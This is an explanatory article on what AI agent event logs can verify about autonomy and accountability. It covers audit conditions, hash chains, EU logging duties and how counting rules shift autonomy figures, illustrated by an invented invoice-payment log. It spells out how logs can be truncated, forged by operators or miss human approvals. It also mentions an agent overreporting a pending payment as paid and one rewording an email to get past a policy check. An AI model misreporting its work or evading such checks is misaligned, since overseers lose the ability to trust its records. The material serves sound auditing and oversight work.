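# What event logs of AI agent actions can and cannot verify about autonomy

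## What an agent's event log records and what autonomy means

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tools let the model do things outside the conversation, such as searching files, running commands, sending email or paying a bill. The software around the model usually keeps an event log, a time-ordered record with one entry for each tool call, approval, interruption or error. Companies use these logs to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. AI companies also use them to compute statistics on how independently their agents work. How well a log serves either purpose depends on what the software records and on what people mean by "autonomy".

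Researchers have not settled what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition includes independence, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure how independent agents are. Tool use is easier to observe, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage data, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions.

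### How an agent acts

The model requests actions, and a separate program, the scaffold, carries them out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer first gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The scaffold runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which then either requests another tool or gives its final answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request has an identifier so that the scaffold can match the result to it, and the scaffold can mark a result as an error.

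The model has no access to a tool's inner workings. If the tool pays bills, the model's report of whether a payment went through is based only on the text the tool returns.

Web search and code execution are exceptions to this division of labour. Anthropic runs them on its own servers, and the developer's software receives a record of what ran and what it returned.

### The log of an invoice payment

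The log below is invented. A bookkeeper asks an agent to pay an invoice from a supplier, Alder Paper, and the company's settings require a person to approve every payment.

| Entry | Time | Run | Actor | Tool | Arguments | Returned status | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | 118 | user | none | "Pay invoice 2291 from Alder Paper" | received | not needed |
| 2 | 09:00:07 | 118 | agent | read_file | invoice_2291.pdf | success | by setting |
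| 3 | 09:00:12 | 118 | agent | find_order | order 870 | success | by setting |
| 4 | 09:00:20 | 118 | agent | create_payment | €4,800 to account ending 7302 | waiting | requested |
| 5 | 09:03:47 | 118 | user | create_payment | as in entry 4 | none | approved once |
| 6 | 09:03:49 | 118 | agent | create_payment | as in entry 4 | success; payment "pending" | by user |
| 7 | 09:03:56 | 118 | agent | mark_paid | invoice 2291 in the company's ledger | success | by setting |
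| 8 | 09:04:03 | 118 | agent | send_email | to Alder Paper: "Payment sent" | success | by setting |

The time and run fields put the entries in order and tie them to one task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also numbers its events, but the count restarts when the program does. If a user resumes an old session, a later event can therefore have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual for exporting these logs, advises sorting by time first. The actor field identifies who or what caused the entry. Because one agent can pass work to another, Microsoft's documentation for an agent that handles incidents on the Azure cloud includes a field for the name of the agent that invoked each tool.

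The tool and arguments fields record what the agent asked for. They are the most informative fields in the table, but a real log may lack them. Claude Code exports nothing until someone turns on the export, and even then it omits the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls unless an administrator changes further settings. With only the export switched on, the permission entry for a payment tool that the company connected itself would show the generic name "mcp_tool" and neither the amount nor the account. Microsoft's agent automatically logs the input and output of every tool call.

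The returned status is what the tool sent back to the scaffold. "Success" means the tool finished without reporting an error. In entry 6, the tool also passed on the payment service's status for the payment, which was "pending".

The approval field shows what allowed the call to go ahead, but it can be hard to interpret. Claude Code distinguishes a one-time "yes", a "yes, and don't ask again", a decision by a script the company has attached, and a decision by configuration. The configuration label covers project settings, company policy, inherently safe tools, and permissions that a person granted earlier in the same session. Anthropic notes that the entry does not indicate which of these applied. If the bookkeeper had clicked "don't ask again", the next payment would appear as an automatic decision, even though a person had given standing permission for it. In sessions without an interactive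 screen, an automatic decision can instead look like the user's own, because Claude Code records later automatic matches with the same label as the user's original choice.

### Who else holds a record

The company that operates the scaffold holds the log above. The model provider and the service that moved the money also hold records of the same payment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a proposal for making agents easier to trace, recommends that both the firms that run agents for users and the providers of tools and services keep activity logs, so that investigators can attribute an incident afterwards.

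The operator of the scaffold sees more of the run than anyone else. Its log can include every call, approval and returned result, but it doesn't record what a tool did beyond what the tool's reply contains.

The model provider receives the conversation that the scaffold sends with each request, including earlier tool results. The click in entry 5 happens between two requests. Unless the scaffold mentions it in the next one, the provider sees only a gap of three and a half minutes, which a slow computer could equally have caused. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. It also says it cannot see a human review that happens later in the customer's system, or tell whether the financial trades its model orders are executed. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where it supplies both the scaffold and the model. The provider's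 copy of a tool result also comes from the scaffold, so agreement between the provider's and the scaffold's records adds little to the evidence that money moved.

The payment service receives a request with an amount, an account and the company's credentials. It does not receive the bookkeeper's instruction or the invoice, and it may be unable to tell an agent's request from a person's, which is why *Visibility into AI Agents* also proposes identifiers that mark a request as coming from an agent. Of the three records, only the service's continues after 09:04. It may also contain a human decision that the other two lack. For example, Adyen, a payment company, describes a review option in its *Payout lifecycle* documentation in which a member of the customer's team approves the payout inside Adyen's system after the software has submitted it.

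### The plan, the log and the final report

An agent often states a plan before it starts and writes a report when it finishes. Suppose the invoice agent began with "I will check the invoice against the order, ask for approval and pay it", and ended with "I checked invoice 2291 against the order and paid it." The agent wrote both sentences, but the scaffold wrote the log between them, so a reader can check the agent's account of its work against the log.

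The log supports only part of the agent's report. Entry 3 shows that the agent retrieved order 870. No entry shows that it compared the order with the invoice, because a comparison needs no tool call. The report says "paid", but the log shows the payment as still pending. The company's ledger also says "paid", but only because the agent wrote that in entry 7, so an auditor can't use the ledger to confirm the report independently.

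The log also contains text the agent wrote, such as the email in entry 8. That entry is good evidence that the agent sent the email but no evidence that its contents were true. The same applies to a model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes guidance that developers should log reasoning traces, including rejected plans, alongside tool calls and results. Reviewers could then inspect the traces later, though these would still be the agent's own statements.

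### What autonomy means

Writers on agents use "autonomy" for what an agent can do alone, what its designers let it do alone, and what it actually does alone. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which is close to capability and which researchers measure by testing. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define it in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can choose this level separately from the agent's capability. Anthropic uses the word for how independently of human direction and oversight an agent operates in a particular deployment, and attributes this to the model, the user and the product together. This third sense, exercised autonomy, is the one that matters for statistics from usage logs.

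The invoice example shows how far these can differ. The agent may be able to pay a bill without help, but it waited for the bookkeeper because the company's settings required it to. If the company raised the limit for unapproved payments to €5,000, the same model would pay the same invoice without waiting, and a statistic on exercised autonomy would rise with no change in capability. Settings alone do not determine exercised autonomy either, since a user who has allowed everything in advance may still watch the screen and interrupt.

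Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A limited set of tools restricts that capacity. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

Their scale has five levels, each named after the role of the user and illustrated with the same request to an agent, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an *operator* who plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on demand. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator* who divides the tasks with the agent, works in parallel with it, and can edit the plan or take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads the work and asks for the user's preferences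 and expertise, and the user can request changes but may have no means of taking direct control. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent consults only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password or wants to take an action that requires consent. At level 5 the user is an *observer* whose only control is an emergency off-switch. The user follows the work mainly through the agent's activity logs, which contain no record of anyone's approval.

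The invoice run fits level 4. Feng and colleagues warn that an approver can start rubber-stamping. Entry 5 would look the same whether the bookkeeper spent three minutes checking the invoice or spent that time on the telephone and then approved it in one second.

They also propose a test for assigning a level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. This test fits their definition imperfectly because it mixes capability with design. An agent that fails alone because it lacks skill is assigned a lower level, even if its designers never meant it to consult anyone.

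A second scale rates tasks instead of agents. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, modelled on O\*NET, a database of American occupations and the work they involve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thinks current AI automates the task. The ratings are labelled AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research.

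| Level | Part played by AI | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used; adds nothing | Do all the work |
| AL1 | Marginal; occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| AL2 | Assists; speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates; does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
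| AL4 | Leads; completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve outputs |
| AL5 | Autonomous; works from start to finish | Little or no involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". A rater has to decide where "large chunks" become "most of the task", and a log has no field for that. The invoice run looks like AL4, since the agent did nearly everything from a one-line request and a person approved the payment. But one run is not enough to rate invoice payment as a task, because the company may give its agent only the simple invoices and leave disputed ones to the bookkeeper.

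### Four claims in one sentence

"The agent paid the invoice on its own" contains four claims: the agent made the call, the call took effect, the effect was what the company wanted, and no human directed the agent. The invoice log supports these claims to very different degrees.

The log is good evidence that the call was made. Entry 6 gives the time, the tool, the amount and the account, and the payment service should have a matching request. The remaining doubt is whether the log is complete and unaltered. Tamper-evident records like those tested in *Auditable Agents* (2026) are meant to address this problem.

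The log ends before showing whether the payment took effect. The Singapore guidance lists a tool's outputs and its outcomes as separate things to log, which matters for payments because a tool can reply before the outcome is known. Web servers, for example, reply "202 Accepted" to a request that they have received but may not complete. *202 Accepted*, a short guide to the code, notes that the specification calls this reply "intentionally non-committal". A "pending" payment is much like this. *The Payout object*, from the reference manual of Stripe, another payment company, describes a payout as pending until it goes to the bank, then in transit, and then paid, failed or canceled within five business days. Some payouts that fail first show as "paid". Money can also be returned after it has been sent, which Stripe's *Manage payouts* says typically takes two to three business days, and longer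 in some countries. Even if the agent had checked again at 09:10 and found "paid", the company would need the payment service's later record, or Alder Paper's bank statement, to be sure.

The log alone cannot establish whether the payment had the intended effect. It records that €4,800 went to an account ending in 7302, but not whether that account belongs to Alder Paper, whether the paper arrived, or whether someone had already paid the invoice the week before. If a fraudster had sent the invoice with a changed account number, all eight entries could be the same. The approval shows that the bookkeeper accepted the payment, but not that the payment was correct.

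The claim that no human directed the agent is independent of the other three, since an agent can do the wrong thing without human direction. The log for this run contradicts the claim, because it shows that a person made the request and a person approved the payment. Even if entries 4 and 5 were absent and entry 6 read "by setting" instead of "by user", the log would show only that the scaffold recorded no approval from a person at that moment. The bookkeeper might have granted permission earlier in the session, watched each step on the screen, or approved the payment in the payment service's own system, and the company's log might not record any of this.

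## What a log needs before it can support accountability

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) argues that governments and companies cannot manage the risks of agents without knowing who uses them, where, how and for what. The paper assesses agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, which flags problematic behaviour while the agent is running, so that someone can stop it.

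Chan and colleagues outlined these mechanisms but did not build an audit system. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, uses three terms to set out what a log must contain before an investigator can rely on it. *Accountability* means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. *Auditability* means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. *Auditing* means reconstructing what happened from that evidence.

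Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it covers less than the everyday meaning of "accountable" suggests. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company still owes Alder Paper €4,800, whatever the log contains. The log helps people find out whether the bookkeeper, the agent, the approval settings or the payment tool was at fault.

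### Five conditions for an audit

According to Nian and colleagues, an audit ends in a verdict that covers the action, its context, whether the action broke a rule, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each of these five parts depends on a different condition.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
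| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows; amount of work in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the work |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

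A log can record every action but omit the details needed for accountability. Suppose reconstructing a payment requires five fields: time, tool, amount, account and returned status. A log that records every payment but keeps only the time and status covers 100% of the actions but 40% of the fields. An auditor could count the payments but not tell who received the money.

A log needs context because the same final action can have different histories. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and sends the new version after a person approves it. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent tried to get round the check. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. This is a serious gap for autonomy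 statistics, since a missing approval entry does not prove that the agent acted alone.

Checking a rule against a log can have three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the log. For example, checking the rule "payments above €5,000 need a user's approval" requires the amount and the approval. If no entry contains the amount, the result is undecidable, and adding more entries without amounts does not change that. Nian and colleagues prove this as a short proposition, which they call "not a deep result". Someone therefore has to choose the fields before the agent runs, because later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace. The Singapore guidance on agents, which makes auditability one of its ten principles, likewise places it under design and development, ahead of testing and operation.

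A run counts as auditable if every measure reaches a threshold that the organisation using the agent has chosen. *Auditable Agents* gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The measures are also hard to compute outside a laboratory. To calculate the share of actions that a log covers, an auditor has to know how many actions the agent took in total. A company with only its own log doesn't have that number, unlike an experimenter who scripted the run.

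The evidence on how far current systems fall short is indirect. Nian and colleagues used results from Agent Audit, their own group's tool for finding security flaws in program code. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 269 of them classed as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure what the projects log. Many of the findings may also be false positives. When the group ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

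### A hash chain with three entries

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function, written H below, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a change of one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint under a good function such as SHA-256. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

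h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry and h(i) is its fingerprint. The table applies the formula to three entries from the invoice log. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters; real SHA-256 fingerprints have 64.

| i | Entry e(i) | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; fixed starting value | none | 0000 |
| 1 | Agent requests payment of €4,800 to account ending 7302 | H(0000, e(1)) | 7c1e |
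| 2 | User approves once | H(7c1e, e(2)) | b204 |
| 3 | Tool returns success; payment "pending" | H(b204, e(3)) | 59fa |

If someone later changes the amount in the first entry to €3,800, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 1f63 instead of 7c1e and knows that the entry has changed. If that person also replaces 7c1e with 1f63, the check on the second line fails, because H(1f63, e(2)) is not b204. They then have to replace b204 and then 59fa.

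Once the editor has replaced all three fingerprints, the chain is consistent again. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can do this in a fraction of a second. The forgery is discovered only if somebody else holds a copy of the old last fingerprint, 59fa, and compares it with the new one.

Digital signatures make forgery harder, because anyone altering the log also needs the private key that signed the entries. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their integrity scale, since outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. Signatures give strong protection against an intruder without the key, but much weaker protection against the company that runs the agent if it holds the key and can sign a new version. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, objects to logs under the operator's control for this reason and proposes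 that an independent party keep the evidence.

Deleting entries from the end of a log is even easier than editing them. If someone deletes the third entry and its fingerprint, the first two still pass every check, because b204 was created before the third entry and contains no information about it. An auditor who holds a copy of 59fa would notice that the chain stops at b204. Without that copy, the auditor would see a log that appears to end with the approval.

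A closing entry can help show whether the end of a log is missing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, recommends ending each session with a record that contains the number of entries and a combined hash of the entries before it. If an agent crashes before writing this record, the draft recommends that monitoring software add a substitute marked as crash recovery. An operator who deliberately cut off the end of a log could present the cut as a crash, so the draft also recommends storing the combined hash in a separate system that permits only additions.

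An outside copy protects only the entries written before it. A company that deposits its latest fingerprint every midnight can still rewrite the day's entries at 23:00. Similarly, a signature on an old log shows that nobody has changed the log since it was signed, but the log may already have been false when the company signed it.

The chain also does not protect against an entry that is false when written. If the scaffold writes "user approves once" for a payment that nobody looked at, the function produces a valid fingerprint of the false entry, and the chain stays intact. If the agent sends a second payment through a script that the scaffold does not monitor, there is no entry to hash, and the chain again stays intact.

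Sharif tries to narrow this gap with rules on which software writes a record and when. For high-risk systems under EU law, the draft requires one record before any transfer of money, and a second should follow afterwards. If the second is absent, an auditor can see that a result is missing. In deployments with verified agent identities, the draft also recommends that a component separate from the agent write the log, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out. That component might be a gateway that all requests pass through. Sharif reasons that such a component has no incentive to omit anything, but the company that operates the agent may also operate the gateway. The gateway also cannot record a request that takes another route.

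The draft uses "success" to mean that an action worked if the record is written afterward, but only that the agent had permission to proceed if the record is written beforehand. Counting both kinds of entry together can therefore overstate how many actions worked.

### Matching the operator's log with the receiver's

An auditor can find a missing entry if another party recorded the same action. Suppose the company's log contains 40 agent payments for March, but the payment service lists 42 under the agent's credentials. Either the company's log is incomplete or someone else used the credentials. If an employee sometimes logs in with the same credentials, the auditor cannot tell which. The comparison works much better if the agent has its own credentials, or if its requests contain an identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed.

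If a payment appears only in the company's log, it may never have reached the service, the service may have rejected it, or the log entry may be false. In each case, the auditor can ask about that specific payment.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general design. The user's software records the request and any approvals, the agent records its actions and the work it passes on, and the outside service records what it executed. Every request carries a shared identifier, so an auditor can match the records without a central observer. Without the identifier, the auditor has to match payments by amount, account and time, and can't tell them apart if the company sends two identical payments to the same supplier within a minute.

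For the test to be reliable, the auditor should get the second list directly from the service. If the company downloads the list and passes it on, it can delete the same two lines from both records. Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a variant in which each agent's operator runs its own store of audit records, which they note requires more trust in the operator than an external store would.

Matching also covers only actions that someone else receives. When the invoice agent read the invoice and changed the company's own ledger, no outside party recorded either action. If the agent had also used a second payment service that the auditor did not know about, the log could still match the first service's records perfectly. A match is therefore good evidence that the log is complete for one service over one period, but little evidence about the rest of the agent's work.

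### Which agent, whose authority, which person

Even two matching records may not show who was responsible. The payment service's record shows which credentials the request carried, but several agents may share them. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an investigator can see who made the request but not who started the work or how the add-on became involved. Aegis, the runtime tool they use to demonstrate good logging, has the same weakness because it records the immediate caller and the session but only part of the chain that led to the call.

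Even when every agent is known, it may be unclear what each one was authorized to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. To claim a refund, the user needs to know what instruction each agent received and what it passed on. Permissions can also change during a run, for example when a person approves one exception, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want the records to show each change and its time, not just the permissions at the start.

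Approval is the hardest link to record well. Sharif's format has record types for an agent's decisions and for requests that the agent passes to a person, but none for the person's answer. The closest is an optional "human override" field for cases in which someone intervened. The draft advises identifying that person by a pseudonym or role. A role such as "accounts clerk" protects the person's privacy, but if five clerks share it, an investigator needs another record to find out which of them approved a payment.

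The format also has a mandatory "trust level" from L0 to L4, which the draft defines by how thoroughly the system has verified the agent's identity. Sharif writes that these levels document "the degree of autonomous operation", but they don't measure autonomy, because an agent at any level may need a person's approval for every step or run all night unattended.

Nian and colleagues tested whether text can be attributed to agents without a log. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution at the level of agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the comparison methods reached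 at most 4.2%. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the low scores of the other methods suggest that the test was stricter than picking one agent from the group. The method can identify which agent wrote a text, but it cannot show whether a payment took place or who authorised it.

### Legal duties and draft standards

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that place a system on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations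 that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

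None of the three articles mentions hash chains, signatures or copies held by outside parties, so a company could comply with them using a log it can edit. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, probably including one that pays a company's suppliers.

Sharif wrote *Agent Audit Trail* partly to fill in the technical detail that Article 12 leaves out, but the paper is unreliable on the law. Its revision of 19 August 2026 still gives August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26.

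Sharif's draft also has no formal standing in the standards process of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's page for the draft lists it as an individual submission, which anyone can make. Its heading reads "Standards Track", but that is the status Sharif hopes it will reach. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews or replaces it.

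Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is likewise an individual submission. In May 2026 Kühlewind asked the IETF for a meeting on the subject, titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. Work continued after that, and *Decision Records* (2026), a draft from August, was written "in preparation for the proposed AUDIT working group". Companies that want to follow a common standard for agent logs therefore have several proposals but no agreed text.

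### Objections to detailed logs

Existing monitoring tools, which trace each step of a run and show it on a dashboard, may not record enough to support accountability. Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can display prompts and tool names while leaving out approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against later changes. An operator can see from it that something happened, but an auditor may be unable to determine whether the action followed the rules or who was responsible. The argument is convincing for tools with these gaps, but it doesn't show that monitoring and auditing need separate systems, since a company could add the missing fields and protections to the tool it already has.

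Another objection is that preventing harm matters more than documenting it. This has some force for payments, because a log cannot bring the money back. Nian and colleagues answer that even when a system blocks actions, someone still has to explain why it blocked one, allowed another and let a person override a third. In the case of the fraudulent invoice, the agent had permission to make the payment and the bookkeeper approved it, so a rule about permissions would not have stopped it. The company would need the log to find out how it happened.

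The same software can both block an agent's actions and log them. Aegis, which comes from the same research group, sits between the model's request and the tool. It searches the arguments for signs of risk, checks them against the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It writes a signed, hash-chained record each time. *Auditable Agents* reports tests in which Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Attackers who adapted to the tool might do better than a fixed set. The paper reports no attempt to alter or shorten Aegis's records, so the results are stronger evidence for its blocking than for its logging.

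Those tests partly answer the objection about overhead. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, and 99% of 1,000 calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds per record.

The storage a log needs depends on what it keeps. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day, with hashes in place of documents and messages, would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year before compression. At the draft's recommended maximum of 64 kilobytes per record, 10,000 records would take up 640 megabytes a day, or more than 230 gigabytes a year. Most companies could still afford this, but it makes copying complete logs to an outside party less attractive than depositing a fingerprint.

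Privacy is a harder problem because the fields that make a log useful often contain personal information. A full record of an office agent's work could include customers' messages, employees' mistakes and bank details. Chan and colleagues discussed how their measures would affect privacy and the concentration of power. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, encrypting or blacking out sensitive fields, and storing hashes instead of content. They concede that they have not established which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

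A log in Sharif's format can leave out details needed for accountability. The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and keeps only their hashes. In an example from the first revision, an agent transfers £500 and the log has six records: the start of the session, a check against sanctions lists, the reply to that check, the agent's decision to approve the transfer, the payment call and the end of the session. None of them shows the recipient in readable form. An auditor can check the original request against its hash, but only if someone kept the request in another system. The log gives the payment call's outcome as "success" but doesn't include the payment service's reply.

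Hashing does not fully remove the privacy problem either. A person who knows that a field contains an amount between €1 and €10,000 can hash every possible amount and see which one matches. Sharif accepts that hashed records may still contain personal data and provides a way to erase them. The operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's time, place in the chain and original hash, so that checking software can accept the broken link. An operator could misuse this to remove an embarrassing entry. The auditor would see that the operator had removed a tool call, when, and for what stated reason, but could no longer read it.

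Nobody can read 10,000 records a day. Software can check them against rules such as "this tool requires prior approval", if the records contain the necessary fields. It is much less able to check a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", which depends on what the words mean and what the recipient already knows. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to the first kind of rule and list the second as an open problem, so people still have to choose which records to read and judge them.

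## How counting rules change an autonomy statistic

An autonomy figure depends on what someone chooses to count, even when the log is complete and accurate. Different reasonable choices can produce a figure of 96% or 5% from the same log.

### One month of an agent's work

The numbers in this example are invented. In one month, a company's agent completes 100 runs. Ninety are short jobs, such as paying an invoice, with five events each, one of which is a person's approval. The other ten are long jobs, such as reconciling a year's accounts, with 200 events each. Five of the long runs each include one approval by a person, and nobody steps in during the other five. The count leaves out the user's opening request, which every run has.

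| Runs | Number | Events in each | Total events | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 5 | 450 | 90 |
| Long, with an approval | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Long, without an approval | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 2,450 | 95 |

The 100 runs contain 2,450 events, of which 95 are human approvals, each in a different run. The other 2,355 events involve no human action, so the event share is 96%. Only five runs involve no human action, so the run share is 5%.

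An analyst could also calculate the event share within each run and average the 100 results. This gives 82%, because most runs are short and have a share of 80%.

All three figures are correct. The event share helps a company estimate how often the agent will interrupt its staff, while the run share is the proportion of jobs the agent finished with no recorded human action. A company that publishes "96% autonomous" without naming the unit may lead readers to think that people were involved in only 4% of jobs.

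Now suppose an accountant read the results of four of the five unapproved runs before the company used them, but the log did not record this. Adding the four reviews to the log as events would lower the run share from 5% to 1%, but the event share would still be 96%. A run share is therefore much more sensitive than an event share to missing records of human work, since one missing entry can change the label of a whole run.

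### Steps, tasks and interventions

Several proposed autonomy measures differ in the same way. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) defines an "Autonomy Index" as one minus the ratio of human interventions to steps. In its example, people intervene in five of the 50 steps of a financial audit, so the index is 90%. In a run share, the same audit would count as a run with human involvement. The Human Intervention Rate in *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, is instead the share of steps that people contribute. It would be 3.9% for the month above.

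Both measures depend on what counts as a step. Suppose the company updates its scaffold to log two entries for each agent action, one for the request and one for the result. The event share rises from 96% to 98% and the run share stays at 5%, although the agent and the staff work as before.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the whole task as the unit. Their TCR@k is the share of all tasks that an agent completes successfully with at most k human interventions, so TCR@0 is the share it completes alone. If all 100 runs in the example succeeded, TCR@0 would be 5% and TCR@1 would be 100%, because no run needed more than one approval. A single value of k can therefore mislead, and Kolluri and colleagues recommend plotting TCR@k against k.

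They also add up the interventions in all successful tasks and call the total the "HITL load", for "human in the loop". This total excludes failed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing more often, and the load is only informative alongside the completion rate.

The number of interventions also depends on what the agent asks people to approve. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email from an untrusted source that lists ten jobs. The agent can ask for approval before each job, or ask the user once to vouch for the email and then do all ten. Asking once reduces the count from ten interventions to one, although the agent performs the same ten actions.

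Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, also argue for measuring autonomy by task, but their tasks are smaller than a run. They define tasks as the executable pieces into which an agent divides a goal, so an agent that plans in finer pieces has more tasks. They also distinguish an agent's authority to make decisions from the autonomy it exercises in practice.

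Some published "autonomy" figures measure authority. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, counted the tool calls that their security policy could not clear and assumed that a person would have approved each one, without observing any approvals.

### What a rule would leave to an agent

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, calculated both an event share and a run share from a public log of a multinational company's purchasing process. The log contains 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events, and each case corresponds to a run. It records work done by the company's staff and ordinary software, not by AI agents.

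The question was how many of the decisions in this process a company could hand to an agent under a fixed rule. After each event except the last in a case, someone has to choose what to do next. The rule sends this choice to a person if the log contains fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if a score based on the money involved is above a limit, or if the next step is too hard to predict. To measure predictability, Pal and Bhattacharya used entropy:

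H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the fraction of past cases in which step a came next. The entropy is 0 bits if the same step always follows, 1 bit if two steps follow equally often, and 2 bits if four do.

The event share is the proportion of all these choices that the rule leaves to the agent. The case share is the proportion of cases in which the rule leaves every choice to the agent.

| Entropy limit | Event share | Case share |
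|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |
| 2.0 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |

The case share is lower because a single referral to a person excludes a case. Half of the cases have five events or fewer, and a case with five events has four choices. If each choice independently had a 53.3% chance of staying with the agent, all four would stay with the agent in about 8% of such cases (0.533⁴), which is close to the actual 7.1%.

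The same calculation for the 2.0-bit limit gives 27%, far below the actual 49.6%, so the choices are not independent. Pal and Bhattacharya traced the jump to 33 common situations, many of which involved creating an order or receiving goods or an invoice. In the most recent fifth of the cases, these situations accounted for only 13.4% of the choices but occurred in 69.1% of the cases. Raising the limit to 2.0 bits let the agent handle them, which removed the only referral in many cases. The case share cannot be calculated from the event share without knowing how the referrals were distributed.

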